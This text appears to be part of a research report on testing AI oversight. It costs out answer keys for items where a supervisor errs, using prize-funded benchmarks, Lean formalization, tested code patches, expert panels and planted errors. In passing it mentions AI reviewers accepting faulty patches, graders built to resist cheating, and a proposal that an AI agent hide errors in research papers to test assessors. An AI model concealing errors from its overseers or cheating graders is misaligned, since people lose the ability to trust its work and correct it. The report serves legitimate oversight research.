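*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used a $500,000 prize pool to attract questions, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 and $500 for each of the next 500. The other questions earned no prize money, although their writers could become co-authors of the paper. The prizes come to $200 for each of the 2,500 published questions, or about $750 for each of the 668 that Zhai and colleagues later found sound as published. The higher figure is a little unfair, because some of the remaining questions needed only a new explanation. Neither figure includes the reviewers' time.

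FrontierMath's prices are less certain. A LessWrong user called flying buttress cites job adverts that seemed to offer $300 to $1,000 per problem, and estimates a total of $400,000 to $2 million, assuming about 1,000 problems. At the same rates, the original 350 problems would have cost $105,000 to $350,000, not counting staff.

Checking an existing item is much cheaper than writing a hard one. *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal consultations, paid two law graduates $15 an hour, and each sorted 800 consultations in 15 hours, or about one a minute. *KoBLEX* (2025), a set of Korean legal questions, paid legal experts about $75 for 80 items, which took about two and a half hours. *M2-Verify* (2026) paid 92 people with graduate degrees an average of $14 an hour to check scientific claims.

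These prices are for quick checks. Annotators for *MRMR* (2025), a test of searching for expert-level material, spent 10 minutes on each question at a base rate of $7 an hour. They saw the recorded answer and an AI-written explanation before judging it. Programmers checking problems for *UniCode* (2025) took about 16 minutes each. People who have to work out a hard answer take longer. The non-experts in Rein and Bowman's *GPQA* (2023) and the clinicians in FindTheFlaws both spent about half an hour per question.

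For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain asked 18 people in the industry about automatically graded tasks, which AI companies buy mainly for training. Several said a task costs $200 to $2,000. Prices of $20,000 are rare and apply to especially complex software tasks. Part of the expense comes from making the grader hard to cheat, which takes many rounds of revision. Exclusive rights, which a researcher would need to keep a purchased test set private, cost four to five times as much.

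Some costs recur with each new AI system. Grading one system's written proofs takes about 20 to 30 referee reports, judging by the second round of First Proof. If each report took four hours at $100 an hour, grading would cost $8,000 to $12,000 per system. An answer key that a program can apply costs almost nothing to reuse until its answers leak.

### Formal proofs and open conjectures

In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used about 30,000 AI agents to translate a 500-page combinatorics textbook into Lean in a week. They estimate the computing cost at $100,000, or about $300 for each of the 340 main theorems and definitions. Around half of the input went to agents that stopped early because of technical problems, and Gloeckle and colleagues think the same models could do the work for a third to a tenth of the price.

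They only spot-checked whether the Lean statements matched the book. Having someone who reads Lean spend half an hour on each of the 340, at $100 an hour, would add $17,000. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project to formalize papers on economics and computation, describes this human check as the expensive part left after the AI agents and Lean have finished.

A single theorem can cost far more than $300 if Lean's library lacks the background. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Zhang, Delaval and colleagues, 2026) reports spending about $25,000 on AI subscriptions and servers to formalize a famous theorem about three-dimensional shapes. One classical result, which the source book mentions in a footnote, took about 650,000 lines of Lean. The $25,000 excludes pay for the three engineers and a group of mathematicians who began preparing in May 2026. The main work took just over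 two weeks in September. If the engineers had worked full-time for four months at $10,000 a month each, their pay would have added $120,000.

Paying an AI system to settle open conjectures costs even more, because most attempts fail. In the fixed run of FrontierMath Erdős, which limited each attempt to $300 and 72 hours, GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures using roughly $20,000 of computing, or about $10,000 each. Across all attempts, Epoch AI spent over $220,000 to solve five, or more than $44,000 each. The successful attempts cost only $47 to $1,384 each, but 172 attempts on other problems solved nothing.

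Expert supervisors would probably have been wrong only about the two disproofs, and the cost comes to over $110,000 for each of those. It is much cheaper to wait for other people to publish solutions and pay only to check the statements.

### The cost of a usable divergent item

A divergent item is usable if the key is right and the supervisor is wrong. If a key costs $k$ per item, the supervisor's judgement costs $s$, and a share $u$ of the items turn out to be usable, each usable item costs

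$$\frac{k+s}{u}$$

plus the cost of re-checking.

Suppose a study needs 250 divergent items and the supervisor is wrong on 20% of all items. Researchers must obtain keys for 1,250 items. If three experts each spend half an hour on every item, at $100 an hour, the keys cost $187,500, or $750 per divergent item. Telling a student who scores 60% from one who scores 55% takes 750 divergent items, which would cost $562,500.

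This assumes a perfect key and a free supervisor. If the key is wrong on 5% of items, independently of the supervisor, only 19% of the items are usable, so the study needs 1,316. The full budget might look like this:

| Expense | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keys for 1,316 items | Three experts, half an hour each, at $100 an hour | $197,400 |
| Supervisor's judgements | Half an hour each, at $30 an hour | $19,740 |
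| Re-checking 303 divergent items | Two new experts, half an hour each, at $100 an hour | $30,300 |
| Re-checking 300 of the other items | The same | $30,000 |
| Total | | $277,440 |

The total is about $1,110 for each of the 250 usable items. The hourly rate affects the total most. At $15 an hour, the experts' work would cost about $39,000 instead of $258,000, but only if people paid that rate could answer the questions as accurately.

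Measuring how well people do without help can also be a separate expense. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $70,000 grant that paid partly for a tournament to measure how mathematicians perform on some of the benchmark's problems.

### Screening for likely errors

Researchers can save money by obtaining keys mainly for items the supervisor is likely to get wrong, such as those on which the supervisor reports low confidence. In the simple budget, a screen that raised the error rate from 20% to 40% would halve the number of keys to 625 and their cost to $93,750. But the sample would then miss the supervisor's confident errors, which a student may copy more often and a supervisor is least likely to catch.

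The remedy is to key a random sample from each group and weight each item by the number of candidates in its group divided by the number keyed in that group. Suppose the screen flags 1,000 of 3,000 candidates, and the supervisor is wrong on 40% of the flagged candidates and 10% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Items keyed | 500 | 500 |
| Weight | 2 | 4 |
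| Divergent items | 200 | 50 |
| Student correct on divergent items | 140 (70%) | 10 (20%) |

The student's weighted score on divergent items is

$$\frac{2 \times 140 + 4 \times 10}{2 \times 200 + 4 \times 50} = 53\%$$

Without the weights, the score would be 60%, and scoring only the flagged items would give 70%. The weighted score has a margin of error of about 6 points, similar to what 250 unscreened divergent items would give. Researchers still have to key some unflagged items, because weighting can't correct for a group that was never sampled.

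The 1,000 keys cost $150,000, so the saving is $37,500, not half. If the supervisor is a person paid $15 per judgement, screening 3,000 candidates instead of judging 1,250 items adds $26,250, which uses up most of the saving. Screening makes more sense when the supervisor is a small model whose judgements cost almost nothing.

### Comparing the five sources

| Source | Coverage | Main cost | Delay | Typical key error | Resemblance to real oversight gaps |
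|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and games | Narrow | Formalizing, and checking the statements | Days to months | A formal statement that differs from the question | Low, except for technical proofs |
| Tested code | Moderate | Checking the tests | Days to weeks | Tests that are too weak or too strict | High for short patches, low for huge programs |
| Forecasts and unpublished results | Moderate | Waiting, and the number of questions | Days to years | A wrong or disputed resolution | Moderate, higher for research results |
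| Expert panels | Wide | Experts' time | Weeks to months | A belief the whole field shares | High for non-expert supervisors, low for experts |
| Tasks built with a known solution | Wide | Checking that each fault is real | Days to weeks | A harmless change, or a second fault nobody planted | Uncertain, since real faults may be harder to find |

No source is best in every column, so most studies should use two whose answer keys fail in different ways. The second can be smaller if it only needs to detect a large drop in performance. With 60 divergent items and a score of about 60%, the margin of error is about 12 points, so the second source can show that a method has stopped working but can't detect a slight decline.

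### Three choices

For someone who reviews AI-written software, the best main source is real patches that pass a project's original tests but fail on an input the request clearly covers. Many such patches already exist, so most of the money goes on confirming the faults. Suppose two engineers each spend half an hour on a candidate, at $100 an hour. If 23 of every 55 candidates are confirmed as wrong, as with the Django patches described earlier, each confirmed fault costs about $240. The AI reviewers in that study accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches, so a divergent item (a wrong patch that the reviewer accepts) would cost at most about $530. A study using these patches also needs correct ones for comparison.

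The second source should be a panel of engineers who compare each patch with the request but don't see the test results. They may overlook a rare input, but they can notice that a patch solves the wrong problem. They should judge design separately from correctness. Neither source covers programs too long for anyone to read, or attacks that neither the test writers nor the engineers anticipate.

A non-expert who judges scientific claims needs an expert panel as the main source of ground truth. Finding the judge's errors is relatively cheap in this case because non-experts make so many. GPQA's non-experts got 66% of questions wrong, so at $150 per answer key, each error would cost about $230 to find. If the judge is an expert, the panel probably shares many of the judge's mistakes, and unpublished experimental results would be a better main source.

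Those results make a good second source for the non-expert, because a measurement can contradict what the whole panel believes. A laboratory that already plans to run the experiments can collect predictions cheaply, but it may run few of them. If it runs 50 experiments a year and the judge is wrong about 20, the margin of error on those 20 is about 21 points. This combination doesn't cover widely held beliefs that no laboratory is testing, or disputes over how strong evidence must be to establish a claim.

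Assessing alignment research is the hardest of the three cases. The best main source is projects finished after the model's training data ends, because the assessor has to interpret real experiments whose later results are known. Projects in which later experiments settled the question are preferable, since otherwise the answer key may be only the project team's opinion. Such projects are scarce, and somebody has to reconstruct what the team knew at each stage.

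Planted errors are a good second source. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team prompt an AI agent to hide errors in a set of research papers, while another team tries to find them with an agent's help. The FLAWS results suggest that this could be affordable. Each usable divergent item would cost about $175, not counting the cost of producing the errors. This assumes that two experts spend half an hour each checking every planted error, that 93% of the errors are valid, and that the assessor misses 61% of the valid ones, as the best model in FLAWS did. The first team could also plant the same false assumption in several papers to test whether the assessor counts those papers as independent evidence.

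Even together, these sources do not cover the most important judgements. They cannot provide an answer key for judging whether experiments on weaker models are evidence about a much more capable one, or for judging arguments that no human can follow. Bowkis and colleagues also include deciding which research directions deserve resources among the fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. A finished project shows where one direction led, but not what the researchers would have learned from the directions they rejected.
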